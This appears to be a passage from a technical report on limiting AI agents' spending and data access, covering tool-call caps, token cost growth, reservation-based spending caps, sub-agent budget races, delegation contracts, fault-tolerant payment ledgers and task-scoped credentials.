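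An equal cap doesn't mean equal cost, because an agent that knows it has calls left may use more of them. Liu and colleagues also measured the cost per question, including tokens, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the question sets:

| Agent | Cap per tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| Without the note | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| Without the note | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
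| With the note | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

At the same cap of 10, the note raised the cost by about 30%. But the agent with the note was cheaper and more accurate than the agent without it at a cap of 30, and it matched the accuracy of the agent with a cap of 100 for about two-thirds of the cost. This suggests that the note improves results for the money, at least for this model and these questions. The gain is only about 2 points, though, and repeated runs of this model in the main experiment varied by 1.2 points.

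Liu and colleagues then built a fuller system, BATS, which also plans and checks its answers according to the remaining budget. With the same model and a cap of 100 calls per tool, it answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary agent. Much of the gain came from using more of the budget, since BATS keeps making new attempts until the budget runs out. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, it scored 18.7%. In a fairer comparison on 200 questions, BATS also beat repeated runs of an ordinary agent at similar or lower cost.

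Other results are mixed. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) tested a budget controller with three models on four sets of questions and found that it helped more in some cases than in others. A larger budget sometimes brought no improvement, and the controller couldn't make up for an agent having retrieved the wrong material.

Models are poor at estimating how much budget they need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed partial runs by five frontier agents and asked for upper and lower estimates of the budget needed to finish. Agents that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at the estimates, with a correlation of about 0.35 between the two. *AllocBench* (2026) found that even the frontier models it tested were too optimistic.

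Models also use calls on the wrong questions. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven models describe people, places and other entities, with and without web search. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched 32% of the time and still scored 0.85. Searching only where it turned out to help would have meant searching 39% of the time and scoring 0.94. GPT-5.5 was therefore making about the right number of searches, but often on the wrong questions, and a cap on the number wouldn't correct that. For six open models, Wu and colleagues trained a small program to predict from the model's internal state whether it needed help. When calls were limited, using them on the questions with the highest predicted need improved the average results.

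An agent that knows its budget may still exceed it. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), where each tool had a price, feedback about costs in the prompt helped agents complete more tasks. But GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget in 32.8% of tasks, while the versions in which software enforced the limit never did.

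## Limits on tokens and money within one run

Two runs with the same number of tool calls can differ widely in cost. Model providers usually bill by the token, and an agent resends its whole context to the model at every step. A step late in a run therefore costs more than the same step near the start.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

Suppose the context starts with $c$ tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and request, and each step adds $d$ tokens of model output and tool results. Step $k$ then sends $c + (k-1)d$ tokens to the model. Over $n$ steps, the total input is

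$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl(c + (k-1)d\bigr) = nc + \frac{dn(n-1)}{2}$$

With $c$ = 5,000 and $d$ = 2,000, a run of 20 steps takes 480,000 input tokens and a run of 40 steps takes 1,760,000, which is 3.7 times as many. At the GPT-4o price of $2.50 per million input tokens given in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), the input would cost $1.20 for the shorter run and $4.40 for the longer one.

A large result early in the run makes this much worse. If the agent reads a web page of 50,000 tokens in step 2 of 20, the model receives that page again in each of the 18 later steps. This adds 900,000 tokens, nearly twice the original total. Khan cites a bug report in which a single image, inserted into the prompt as text, took up 254,201 tokens.

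With prompt caching, the provider keeps its processed copy of recently received text and charges less when the same text arrives again. Khan puts Anthropic's price for such text at a tenth of the normal rate. The table applies this discount to every repeated token and leaves out any charge for storing the copy.

| Steps | New tokens | Repeated tokens | Cost, in tokens at full price |
|---|---|---|---|
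| 20 | 43,000 | 437,000 | 86,700 |
| 40 | 83,000 | 1,677,000 | 250,700 |

Caching cuts the input cost by 82% for the shorter run and 86% for the longer one, but doubling the number of steps still multiplies the cost by 2.9. The discount applies only to text that matches the cached text from the beginning of the context. If an agent summarises its history to save space, everything after the change is billed at full price.

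### Overspending that users have reported

Khan collected public reports of agents that ran up unexpected costs. The reports came from 21 software projects on GitHub, where developers share code and users report bugs. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and either offered a setting for cost or tokens or had a complaint about runaway spending. Khan searched for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports from 2023 to 2026.

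Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents. In another 28, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a way to limit spending was missing or broken. Fourteen were requests for such a feature, and five were borderline. In the costliest incident, one user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another user spent $235 in four days because Claude Code was stuck in a loop compacting its context.

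A second person, who had not seen Khan's labels, classified the reports as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, statements by maintainers or feature requests. The two raters agreed on 89.4% of 113 entries, a number that includes three entries Khan later renumbered. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 0.35. The resulting kappa is 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raters had the most trouble separating feature requests from unfixed bugs.

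The kappa of 0.837 doesn't validate the count of 63, because Khan sorted the reports into confirmed incidents, gaps, requests and borderline cases in a separate step, and the second rater's labels don't correspond to those groups. Some passages in the paper still present the kappa as applying to that sorting. Agreement on causes was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.44 across eight categories. Retry loops were the largest category, with 27 of the 110 reports, but another rater might have counted a noticeably different number.

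The catalogue can't show how common overspending is. Khan chose projects partly because people had complained about costs, and nobody knows how many runs finished without trouble. The catalogue also omits closed products such as the coding tool Cursor. In a follow-up, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for complaints about cost and found relevant reports in 12 of them. This makes it less likely that the pattern resulted from the original search method, but the follow-up counted projects rather than runs, and only one person classified the reports.

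Khan also found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. A collection of complaints would be very unlikely to include such cases, since people rarely file bug reports about overruns that were prevented.

### Three ways to enforce a spending cap

The simplest design adds up the cost after each call and alerts someone when the total passes a threshold. The alert doesn't stop the agent, so an agent working at night may keep spending until morning.

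A second design checks the total between calls and refuses the next call once spending has reached the cap. The last call before the refusal can still exceed the cap, by at most the cost of that call if the agent makes one call at a time. Sub-agents that spend at the same time can exceed it by more.

The third design is reservation and settlement. Before a call, the enforcement point sets aside the most that the call could cost. Let $B$ be the cap, $S$ the amount already spent, $R$ the reservations for calls still running, and $m$ the maximum cost of the new call. The call may run only if

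$$S + R + m \le B$$

When the call finishes, the enforcement point removes $m$ from $R$ and adds the actual cost to $S$. Suppose the cap is $10, the agent has spent $9.70, and the next call may cost $0.50 but in fact costs $0.12. The designs give different results:

| Design | Decision | Total at an actual cost of $0.12 | Total if the call had cost $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert after spending | Call runs | $9.82, no alert | $10.20, then an alert |
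| Check between calls | Call runs, because $9.70 is below $10 | $9.82, and the next call may run too | $10.20, then a refusal |
| Reserve and settle | Refusal, because $9.70 + $0.50 = $10.20 | $9.70 | $9.70 |

Of the three, only reservation guarantees that spending stays within the cap, but here it blocks a call that would have fitted. Nobody can know this in advance, because the cost depends on how much text the model writes. The operator can often get the call to run by limiting the length of the answer. If a shorter limit lowers the maximum cost to $0.30, the call can run, and settlement returns the unused $0.18 to the budget.

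Khan compared the designs on an agent that kept retrying a failed step, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of $0.02. Khan's reservation software never exceeded the cap, while five other setups exceeded it in all 30 runs. Three of the five limited only the number of steps, and the other two tracked spending but checked it after each call had returned. The 30 runs of each setup were nearly identical because Khan turned off the randomness in the model's output. Better evidence comes from 160 runs at various levels of randomness, in which the reservation software never exceeded the cap or refused a call without reason.

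Khan wrote the software in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that tries to spend the same budget twice. For a single agent, this check made no difference. A four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate also kept every run under the cap, so the protection came from reserving money before the call.

### How much to reserve

The maximum cost of a model call has an input part and an output part:

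$$m = p_{\text{in}} \cdot \hat{t}_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}} \cdot t_{\text{max}}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per input and output token, $\hat{t}_{\text{in}}$ is a high estimate of the number of input tokens, and $t_{\text{max}}$ is the output limit sent with the request. Input tokens are hard to count exactly because each provider splits text differently. Counting bytes gives a cautious estimate, since a token normally covers at least one byte.

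At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the reservation for a call with a 30,000-byte English prompt and an output limit of 2,000 tokens is $0.075 + $0.02 = $0.095. This counts each byte of the prompt as one token. English text averages roughly four bytes per token, so the prompt contains about 7,500 tokens. If the model writes 500 tokens, the call costs about $0.024, a quarter of the reservation.

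Khan's default method also relies on byte counts, with a safety margin, and typically reserves four to six times the actual cost. The averages over 5,190 calls differ a lot because a minority of calls had very large reservations:

| Method | Reservation relative to actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Byte count with a fixed margin (default) | 6.20 times on average, median 2.51 | Negligible |
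| Adaptive byte count | Median 2.11 times | Negligible |
| Provider's own token counter | About 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds on average |

A smaller margin would free up money, but the default factor of 2 was only just enough in Khan's worst case with Anthropic's models, where the unadjusted estimate was too low by a factor of 1.88. Estimates can be too low because providers may add their own text to a request, for example when they expand tool descriptions.

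Settlement returns the unspent part of the reservation after every call, so reserving too much matters mostly near the cap. If every call reserves $0.50 and costs $0.12, a run with a $10 cap can continue until it has spent more than $9.50. Under a $1 cap, the same reservation could leave almost half the budget unused, and under a $0.40 cap the agent couldn't make its first call. When Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a cap of $0.05, the software admitted 22 and refused 18. The agent had spent $0.0404, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused.

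Large reservations are more of a burden for a company that pays in advance and has many runs open. Khan calculates that the default method would reserve $3,000 a day for 1,000 sessions that cost an average of $0.50 each, or $500 in total.

### Hidden reasoning tokens and incomplete bills

Reasoning models produce intermediate tokens before they answer. Providers charge for these tokens but often don't return them to the customer. Khan puts the hidden volume at 5 to 50 times the visible answer. At $10 per million tokens, a visible answer of 500 tokens costs half a cent, and the hidden reasoning could cost 2.5 to 25 cents.

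Hidden reasoning tokens undermine the reservation if the output limit covers only the visible answer. Khan assumes this is generally the case for reasoning models and excludes them from the guarantee. Whether a limit includes hidden tokens depends on the provider and the setting, so the operator has to check. Some providers also offer a separate limit on reasoning. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, at $15 per million, would add about 1.5 cents to the reservation. Without such a limit, the operator has to guess how much to reserve for reasoning. On tasks with extended reasoning, Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

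Settlement has its own weak point, because it normally relies on the usage that the provider reports. If the agent cancels an answer halfway through, the final usage report may never arrive even though the provider charges for the tokens. Khan simulated a provider that reported too little, with 1,000 runs at each level and a cap of $0.02:

| Share of actual usage reported | Runs over the cap | Average excess |
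|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 666 | 13.9% |
| A fifth | 1,000 | 137.9% |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 354.4% |

Comparing the total with the provider's actual billing every three calls reduced overspending. In a matching simulation where the provider reported only a fifth of the usage, 593 runs exceeded the cap instead of 1,000, and the average excess fell to 22.9%. This check requires up-to-date billing data. Without it, an operator can skip settlement and count the full reservation as spent. This is safe if the reservation was high enough, but it uses up the budget several times faster.

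The formula also covers only model calls, so the reservation has to include a separate maximum price for each paid search or hotel booking.

### What a stop leaves behind

Refusing the next call does not undo the calls that have already run. Say the report agent has to replace a faulty report in the client's shared folder. It deletes the old file, and the cap then blocks the call that would upload the new one. The agent has kept to its budget, but the client has no report. Undoing the deletion might take another model call, and no money is left for that. To avoid this, the operator can treat the deletion and the upload as a unit and reserve the cost of both before either runs.

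Stopping a run can also waste everything the agent has spent. If the agent has spent $10 on research and kept its findings only in its context, ending the run may lose them all. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) address this in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* with a rule that makes the agent save an "artifact" before the money runs out. An artifact can be a draft, a file, a ticket or a checkpoint from which the work can resume.

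The rule compares the share of the budget spent with two thresholds that the operator sets. With thresholds of 60% and 85%, for example, an agent that has a $10 budget and has saved nothing would face these restrictions:

- Up to $6, it may take any action that the other policies permit.
- From $6 to $8.50, the software redirects it towards saving a draft or checkpoint.
- From $8.50, it may take only actions that produce an artifact.
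- At $10, the run stops and counts as a failure if there is still no artifact.

In one of the paper's sample tests, an agent has spent $7 of its $10 budget, has no artifact and asks to continue its research. The software must refuse the request and require the agent to save its work.

Once a valid artifact exists, the rule lifts these restrictions for the rest of the run. An agent could therefore save a thin outline after $2, spend the other $8 on research and lose all of it when the run stops. An operator could prevent this by requiring a new checkpoint every few dollars.

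Percentages are also a rough way to make sure that enough money is left for saving. Tripathi and colleagues give a stricter version that extends the idea of a reservation. Let $C$ be the amount spent, $q$ the maximum cost of the next action and $R_Q$ the most it could cost to save an artifact afterwards. An action that doesn't itself save anything may run only if

$$C + q + R_Q \le B$$

If an agent with a $10 limit has spent $8.90, and the next research step may cost $0.50 and saving a draft may cost $0.80, the total could reach $10.20. The software therefore refuses the research step, which leaves the agent $1.10 to save its work. This rule works only if the estimates are high enough, so hidden reasoning tokens can break it too.

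Tripathi and colleagues compared their full policy system with a simpler one based on roles and lists of permitted tools. In each system, 44 runs used up their budget; 18 of these ended without an artifact in the simpler system, and none did in the full system. The full system completed 86.9% of tasks, compared with 90.7% for the simpler one, but it also enforced many other policies, so the artifact rule may account for little of that loss. The researchers designed the workload themselves and did not fully test whether the saved artifacts were usable, so a run that saved a poor draft could still count as a success.

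### Caps at gateways and providers

Many companies send their model requests through an AI gateway, a service that sits between their applications and the model providers. It can track spending across several providers and block requests without any change to the agent. In June 2026, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, added dollar budgets to its gateway (*Control AI costs with spend limits*, 2026). Customers can set them by model, provider or attributes such as user and team. Cloudflare gives the example of $200 a day for each user and $10,000 a day for the whole gateway.

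As Cloudflare describes it, the gateway blocks requests once spending exceeds the budget. It therefore checks spending between calls, and the request that crosses the limit still goes through. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes the amounts as a "best-effort estimation" from token counts and prices, and refers customers to the provider for exact charges. The limits work only for models whose price the gateway knows.

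By default, a blocked application receives an error until the budget resets. Customers can instead have the gateway switch to a cheaper model. The run can then continue, but it keeps spending money, so the operator needs a second limit on the cheaper model to cap the total. The switch may also happen halfway through a task, leaving a weaker model to make the remaining decisions.

The gateway must also identify whose budget to charge. In the basic version, the application attaches the user's name to each request and the gateway accepts it without checking. An application that attaches the wrong name, by mistake or on purpose, spends someone else's budget. Cloudflare is testing a version that takes the name from the company's login system. Zuplo (2026), which sells a similar gateway, keeps limits for teams and for the whole gateway outside the settings an application's owner controls, so they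 still apply if the owner switches off the application's own policies.

Model providers also set caps. Khan lists spending limits for whole organisations at OpenAI and for workspaces at Anthropic, and budgets at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that can cut off access automatically. An agent can't bypass these by avoiding a gateway, because the provider enforces them on its own servers. But each cap covers only one provider, and a limit on an account applies to all the agents that share it, so when a runaway agent reaches the limit, the others stop too.

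Any delay in counting usage weakens a cap. If an agent spends $1 a minute, a five-minute delay can let it exceed its cap by $5, and a two-day delay by $2,880. Cloudflare describes its tracking as real-time. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* advises customers to detect spikes within minutes from the agent's own activity data, because spikes may not appear in billing data until days later. An operator who relies on a billing alert could therefore learn of a runaway agent long after the run has ended.

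AWS recommends separate budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day, with automatic cut-offs. It also recommends slowing agents down as they approach a limit, so that they can keep working. This gives people time to step in, but an agent that works at half speed for twice as long spends the same amount.

### How companies responded in 2026

Large bills made spending caps a concern for management in 2026. Mint reported in June that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months and had since limited employees to $1,500 a month for each coding tool. Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards, estimated that its clients' spending on AI had grown 13-fold in a year. The growth was concentrated in a few firms. The 1% of clients that spent most per employee paid about $7,450 per person per month, while the median client paid $11.

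Other companies tried to change staff habits. Meta and Amazon dropped the internal leaderboards that had rewarded employees for using more tokens. Many firms also began to choose models more carefully, since a provider's cheaper model sometimes costs a twentieth as much as its most capable one.

In November 2026, Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* cited a Bloomberg report that Apple was limiting its engineers to $200 a day and might reduce the allowance for other staff to $25. Apple's cap would still let an engineer spend about $4,200 in a month of 21 working days. The advertising agency PMG sets a limit of $50 a day. Employees who reach it more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using other models.

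These caps apply to people and periods, so they limit a single run only loosely. An agent stuck in a loop could spend an engineer's $200 daily allowance before lunch, leaving nothing for the rest of the day. A run that continues past midnight may draw on two days' budgets. A separate $10 cap on each run would stop the loop and leave most of the day's allowance.

The main argument against caps is that they discourage experimentation, and the heaviest users may be the ones finding the most valuable uses. Digiday also argues that prices will probably never be lower, so agencies should work out the best uses for AI now. Supporters answer that caps make people consider whether a task needs AI at all. Roast, another agency, found that its cap led some staff to stop using AI for repetitive work that ordinary software might do better. Digiday's evidence comes from executives' accounts and includes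 no measurements of output before and after a cap.

Brainlabs, also an agency, uses checkpoints instead of hard caps. An employee who reaches the limit shows the work to their department head, who raises the limit if the work is good. An operator could do the same within a single run by pausing the report agent at $7, showing the employee the saved draft, and letting the employee decide whether to release the last $3.

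## Sharing a budget among several agents

Suppose the report agent has $0.30 left and starts four sub-agents to draw four charts. Each sub-agent checks the shared balance before starting a model call that costs $0.25. If all four check the balance before any of them records its spending, each finds $0.30, all four calls run, and the agents spend $1.00. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on the order in which the agents' steps run.

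Reserving money before each call prevents the race only if the balance check and the reservation happen in one atomic step, meaning one that no other agent can interrupt. The first sub-agent to check the balance then reserves $0.25, which leaves $0.05, and the enforcement point refuses the other three. Programmers usually do this with a lock. A sub-agent takes the lock, checks the balance, reserves the money, and releases the lock before starting the call, so several calls can still run at once if the budget covers them all.

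### The race in a controlled test

Khan linked 11 of the 110 reports in the overspending catalogue to delegation, and reproduced the race with three sub-agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 under tiny spending caps. Khan ran each version of the test 30 times. In the version without a lock, each call cost 0.023 cents, so three calls cost 0.069 cents. The other versions reserved 0.031 cents per call.

| Version | Cap | Calls that ran | Runs over the cap |
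|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter without a lock | 0.06¢ | 3 of 3 | 30 of 30 |
| Python counter with a lock and reservations | 0.06¢ | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust counter with a lock and reservations | 0.06¢ | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split into three | 0.06¢ | 0 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split into three | 0.10¢ | 3 of 3 | 0 of 30 |

The unlocked counter overspent every time, and the other three designs never did, but some of their results are weak evidence. Splitting 0.06 cents three ways gave each sub-agent 0.02 cents, which is less than one reservation, so no calls ran. The locked Rust version used a much shorter prompt that cost about 0.001 cents per call, so it couldn't have exceeded the cap even without the lock. The locked Python counter is the best comparison with the unlocked one because it had the same cap and prompt.

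The 30 runs of each version were nearly identical, as in Khan's single-agent test, so they show that the race happens in this code but not how often it happens in practice. In further tests with other caps, the unlocked counter allowed overspending only when the cap was below 0.069 cents, the cost of three calls, so a programmer who tested the same code with a higher cap would not see the fault.

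### What ownership types prevent

In Rust, each value has one owner, and code that passes a value to other code can no longer use it. Khan represents a budget as such a value, with no copy operation. Spending or splitting a budget uses up the old one. Spending returns a smaller budget, and splitting returns two that add up to the original.

Khan translated the code with the race condition into Rust in three ways: giving one budget to two sub-agents, copying it, and using the original after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. A programmer who forgets that budgets can't be shared gets an error message before the program runs. A correctly locked counter gives the same protection, but nothing warns a programmer who leaves out the lock.

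The types do not prevent several other failures:

- The estimated cost of a call may be too low. The cap itself is still ordinary arithmetic that happens while the program runs.
- Code may call the model provider directly without using the budget value, or create a new budget if the operator has given it permission to do so.
- Two copies of the program on different machines may each start with the full budget, because the compiler checks only one program at a time.

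Most of the agent frameworks in Khan's catalogue are written in Python, which has no such compiler check. Khan also leaves open whether the protection survives every step of compilation, although no test showed a failure.

In a test with an existing Rust agent framework, four sub-agents drew on a shared pool of $0.05 and together spent $0.04. The pool served requests in order of arrival, and the sub-agents got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. A shared pool can therefore keep total spending within the budget but still leave one agent with too little to do its work.

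### Child budgets that add up to no more than the parent's

An operator can avoid this by giving each sub-agent its own share. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a formal way to do so. It opens with a four-agent research system in which two agents got stuck asking for clarification and ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, at a cost of $47,000. All eight agent frameworks surveyed in the paper could limit iterations and running time, but none had a rule for dividing a budget among agents.

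Under their proposal, every agent works under a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resources, time limit, success criteria and the conditions that end the work. An agent that delegates issues smaller contracts, and their budgets must satisfy

$$\sum_i R_i \le R_{\text{parent}}$$

where $R_i$ is the budget of sub-agent $i$. The rule applies separately to each resource, such as tokens, searches and dollars. Sub-agents can delegate further under the same rule, so each new agent gets a share of the existing budget instead of adding to it.

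Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% as a reserve and dividing the rest equally, by expected difficulty or by negotiation. Say the report agent has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10,000, and expects data retrieval, charts and drafting to need effort in the ratio 3:2:1. The three sub-agents get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens. When an agent finishes, its unused tokens join the reserve:

$$B_{\text{available}} = B_{\text{reserve}} + \sum_{j \in \text{completed}} (b_j - c_j)$$

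Here $b_j$ is the agent's budget and $c_j$ is the amount it used. If the data agent finishes after using 33,000 tokens, it returns 12,000, and 22,000 are then available for an agent that needs more.

Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics. A researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked in sequence under a total budget of 100,000 tokens. The test had "zero violations" in the sense that the budgets handed out never added up to more than the total, but in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. A 15% reserve would not have covered the overrun of 16,000. Because the agents worked one after another, the test didn't show what happens when several spend at the same time.

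Ye and Tan acknowledge that a single call can exceed the limit, because their monitor checks usage only between calls. Reserving each call's maximum usage in advance would prevent this when that maximum is known. The contract software stayed within its limit when Khan tested it with a check before each call.

In another experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second reviewed it. With a contract, they had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds. Without one, they had six rounds and no token limit. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the number of solved problems fell from 42 to 37, a difference that could be due to chance. A few very long runs probably account for much of the saving, since the standard deviation without a contract was about twice the average. Because the token limit, the number of rounds and the prompts all changed together,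 the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

The other two experiments used single agents. On 24 crisis communication tasks, contracts reduced token use by 23% without a significant loss of quality. On 50 logic puzzles, a contract that allowed more reasoning raised the success rate from 70% to 86%.

### A payment that completes after its refund

Dividing a budget correctly at the start doesn't guarantee that the agents will stay within it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a user authorises two payments and a coordinator gives one each to workers A and B:

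1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator waits for a while, concludes that A has failed, and refunds A's credit.
4. B receives the refunded credit and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment completes.

The user authorised two payments, but three have occurred because of the mistaken refund in step 3. The coordinator never assigned more than two credits at once, so a check on how it divided the budget would have found nothing wrong.

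When the reply doesn't arrive, the coordinator can't tell whether the payment service never received the request or carried it out and the reply is late. Refunding the credit is safe only if the service never received the request; otherwise it causes overspending. Waiting longer doesn't settle this, because a network can delay a message past any fixed timeout. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the credit charged until there is proof of what happened.

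Two common safeguards don't solve this. Payment services often accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. A can therefore safely retry its own payment, but the key doesn't stop B's extra payment, which is a different request with a different key. The coordinator could cancel the third payment afterwards, but a cancellation may fail or cost money, and the agents would already have exceeded their authority.

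### The ledger, term by term

Zhu and Wang keep track of every credit with an equation that must hold after every step:

$$\text{Available} + \text{Transit} + \text{Reserved} + \text{Quarantined} + \text{Committed} + \text{Forfeited} = \text{Issued}$$

- Issued is the total that the user authorised, here two payments.
- Available credit is credit that an agent can spend now.
- Credit in transit is on its way from one agent's ledger to another's, and neither agent can spend it.
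- Reserved credit is set aside for a particular payment whose request has not gone out.
- Quarantined credit belongs to a request that may have reached the payment service, with an unknown result.
- Committed credit has paid for something, and a signed receipt confirms it.
- Forfeited credit belongs to a payment whose result the operator has given up trying to learn. Nobody can spend it again.

With this ledger, the example runs differently:

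| Event | Available | Transit | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator sends one credit to each worker | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both workers accept | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B pays and gets a receipt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A reserves its credit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A's request goes out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The wait for a reply times out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
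| A's receipt finally arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 2. The timeout changes nothing, so B has no credit for another payment. If the receipt never arrives, the operator can leave the credit in quarantine or move it to forfeited.

A ledger can balance even if the payment service has charged something that the ledger doesn't contain. The researchers therefore add a second condition, which compares real charges with the authorised total:

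$$\text{actual charges} + \text{maximum charges of unresolved payments} \le \text{Issued}$$

As with model calls, the software reserves the maximum charge and releases any unused part at settlement. The whole maximum counts as spent until the receipt arrives.

Credit can also come back if the payment never happened, but the payment gateway, the software that every payment request must pass through, has to prove this. It first sets up a fence, a rule that rejects any new request issued under the old credit. Then it certifies that it never accepted A's request. Without the fence, a delayed request could arrive just after the gateway had reported that there was none. The certification is also needed because the fence doesn't cancel a request that the gateway accepted earlier.

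The software must also move the credit into quarantine before it sends the request. If the machine crashes between the two steps, the credit stays locked for a payment that was never sent. Zhu and Wang accept this because, if the request went first, a crash could leave a real payment with no credit charged for it.

### When agents lose contact with each other

Suppose a network failure separates two agents while one credit remains that is assigned to neither. Zhu and Wang prove that no system can let either agent spend this credit on its own and also guarantee that only one of them does. If only one agent receives a request, that agent has to approve it. If both receive requests, neither can tell that the other has one, so both approve and the credit is spent twice.

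The operator must therefore choose between two arrangements, each with a drawback. Suppose four agents share $100. One turns out to need $40, and the others need $5 each.

- The operator can divide the money in advance. Each agent gets $25 and can keep working while the network is down. The first agent stops at $25, and $60 sits unused with the other three.
- The operator can keep the money with a coordinator that approves each purchase. The first agent can then have its $40, but an agent that can't reach the coordinator has to wait, even if there is plenty of money left.

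Zhu and Wang combine the two, building on older database methods for sharing a limited quantity. Each agent spends its own share without needing approval, and agents coordinate only to move unused credit. In the example, the first agent could spend $25 during the network failure and receive the other $15 once the connection returned.

A failure in the middle of a transfer could let both sides claim the same money. To prevent this, each transfer has a single decision record that can change only once, from "pending" to either "accepted" or "cancelled". While the transfer is pending, the money stays in transit and neither side can use it. A timeout can't cancel the transfer, because the receiving agent may already have accepted it.

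This protects the limit but doesn't ensure the work gets done. An agent that uses up its share while it is cut off may have to refuse every later purchase. A service that never confirms its payments can also lock up credit indefinitely. Zhu and Wang's tests don't show how much money would get stuck in a real deployment.

### Shared sub-tasks

An agent can have more than one parent, so the division of work isn't always a tree. For example, the data agent and the chart agent may both send their results to the same reviewer. If each parent passes on $3 of its own money, the reviewer has $6. But if both refer to the same $3 from the original budget, the reviewer has only $3, and adding the two reported balances would overstate its budget by $3.

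Zhu and Wang prevent this by giving every unit of credit an identity and a history. The reviewer can combine two credits only if they come from the same original budget, are both still valid, and have no unit in common. The software cancels the old credits and creates the combined one in a single step, so nobody can spend the old ones afterwards. The reviewer can also keep the credits separate and choose one for each purchase. The reviewer doesn't get any of a parent's money just by being connected to that parent in the plan.

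Budgets differ from access rights because only one agent can spend a given dollar, whereas two agents can safely hold the same permission to read a file.

When a sub-agent finishes, it can return only money that it hasn't spent and that isn't reserved for a quarantined payment. If it started with $10, spent $4 and has a $3 payment in quarantine, it can return the remaining $3. The parent must also recognise a repeated return message, or it could add the same $3 twice.

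### The gateway and the other assumptions

All of this depends on every payment, message or other limited action passing through a gateway. If a worker has its own password for the payment service, it can pay without reserving anything, and the ledger will still balance. Zhu and Wang allow for malicious or confused agents, but they assume that the gateway, the ledgers and the issuer of the budget work correctly. They also assume that stored records survive crashes and that nobody can forge receipts.

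They show that the guarantee needs four conditions together, because each failure below breaks it even if the other three conditions hold:

- Two agents reserve the same credit under different keys, and both payments go through with valid receipts.
- The payment service carries out one request twice, while the ledger contains only one payment.
- A receipt reports no charge for a payment that did cost something.
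- The gateway accepts an old request after a new worker has received the same credit.

Many outside services can't meet all these conditions. If a service issues receipts but can't recognise repeated requests, uncertain credit may stay charged forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the operator can keep the ledger consistent but can't know whether it matches what the agent spent. The service must also enforce a maximum charge. For model calls, hidden reasoning tokens or missing usage reports can make the final invoice higher than the amount in the ledger.

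Zhu and Wang tested the design without a language model because they were testing the bookkeeping, not the quality of an agent's decisions. One program checked all 16,592 distinct states of a small model with two credits and two agents, and found no violation. When the researchers allowed refunds after a timeout, the program found the overspending within a few steps. In a separate model of shared sub-tasks, they let the software combine outdated credits without checking for overlap, and four units of credit became eight.

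The researchers also built a prototype with two processes and two databases, and ran ten scenarios in which they killed processes, dropped replies or delayed payments. A separate checking program found no violations across nine forced crashes, and it detected the error when the researchers restored timeout refunds. The prototype didn't include transfers between separate ledgers or the combining of credits from two parents. The evidence for those features consists of mathematical proofs and checks of small models.

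## Narrowing what data a task can reach

Caps on calls and money do little to protect data, because one cheap query can return the whole customer table. What an agent can read depends first on its credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that it or its tools present to a database. A token here is data that a service accepts as proof of permission, not a fragment of text.

### Whose access the agent uses

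Suppose the employee who asks for the quarterly report manages 30 clients. The report needs one client's invoices and finance rows for one quarter. The agent could get this data with the employee's own login, with a service account (an account that belongs to a program), or with a token issued for this task.

| Credential | What the report agent could read | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | Everything the employee can open | The other 29 clients, earlier years, the employee's mailbox |
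| Service account | Everything that any of the agent's tasks requires | Every client in the company, including those this employee may not see |
| Token for the task | One client's invoices and finance rows for one quarter | Little, if whoever issued the token knew what the task needed |

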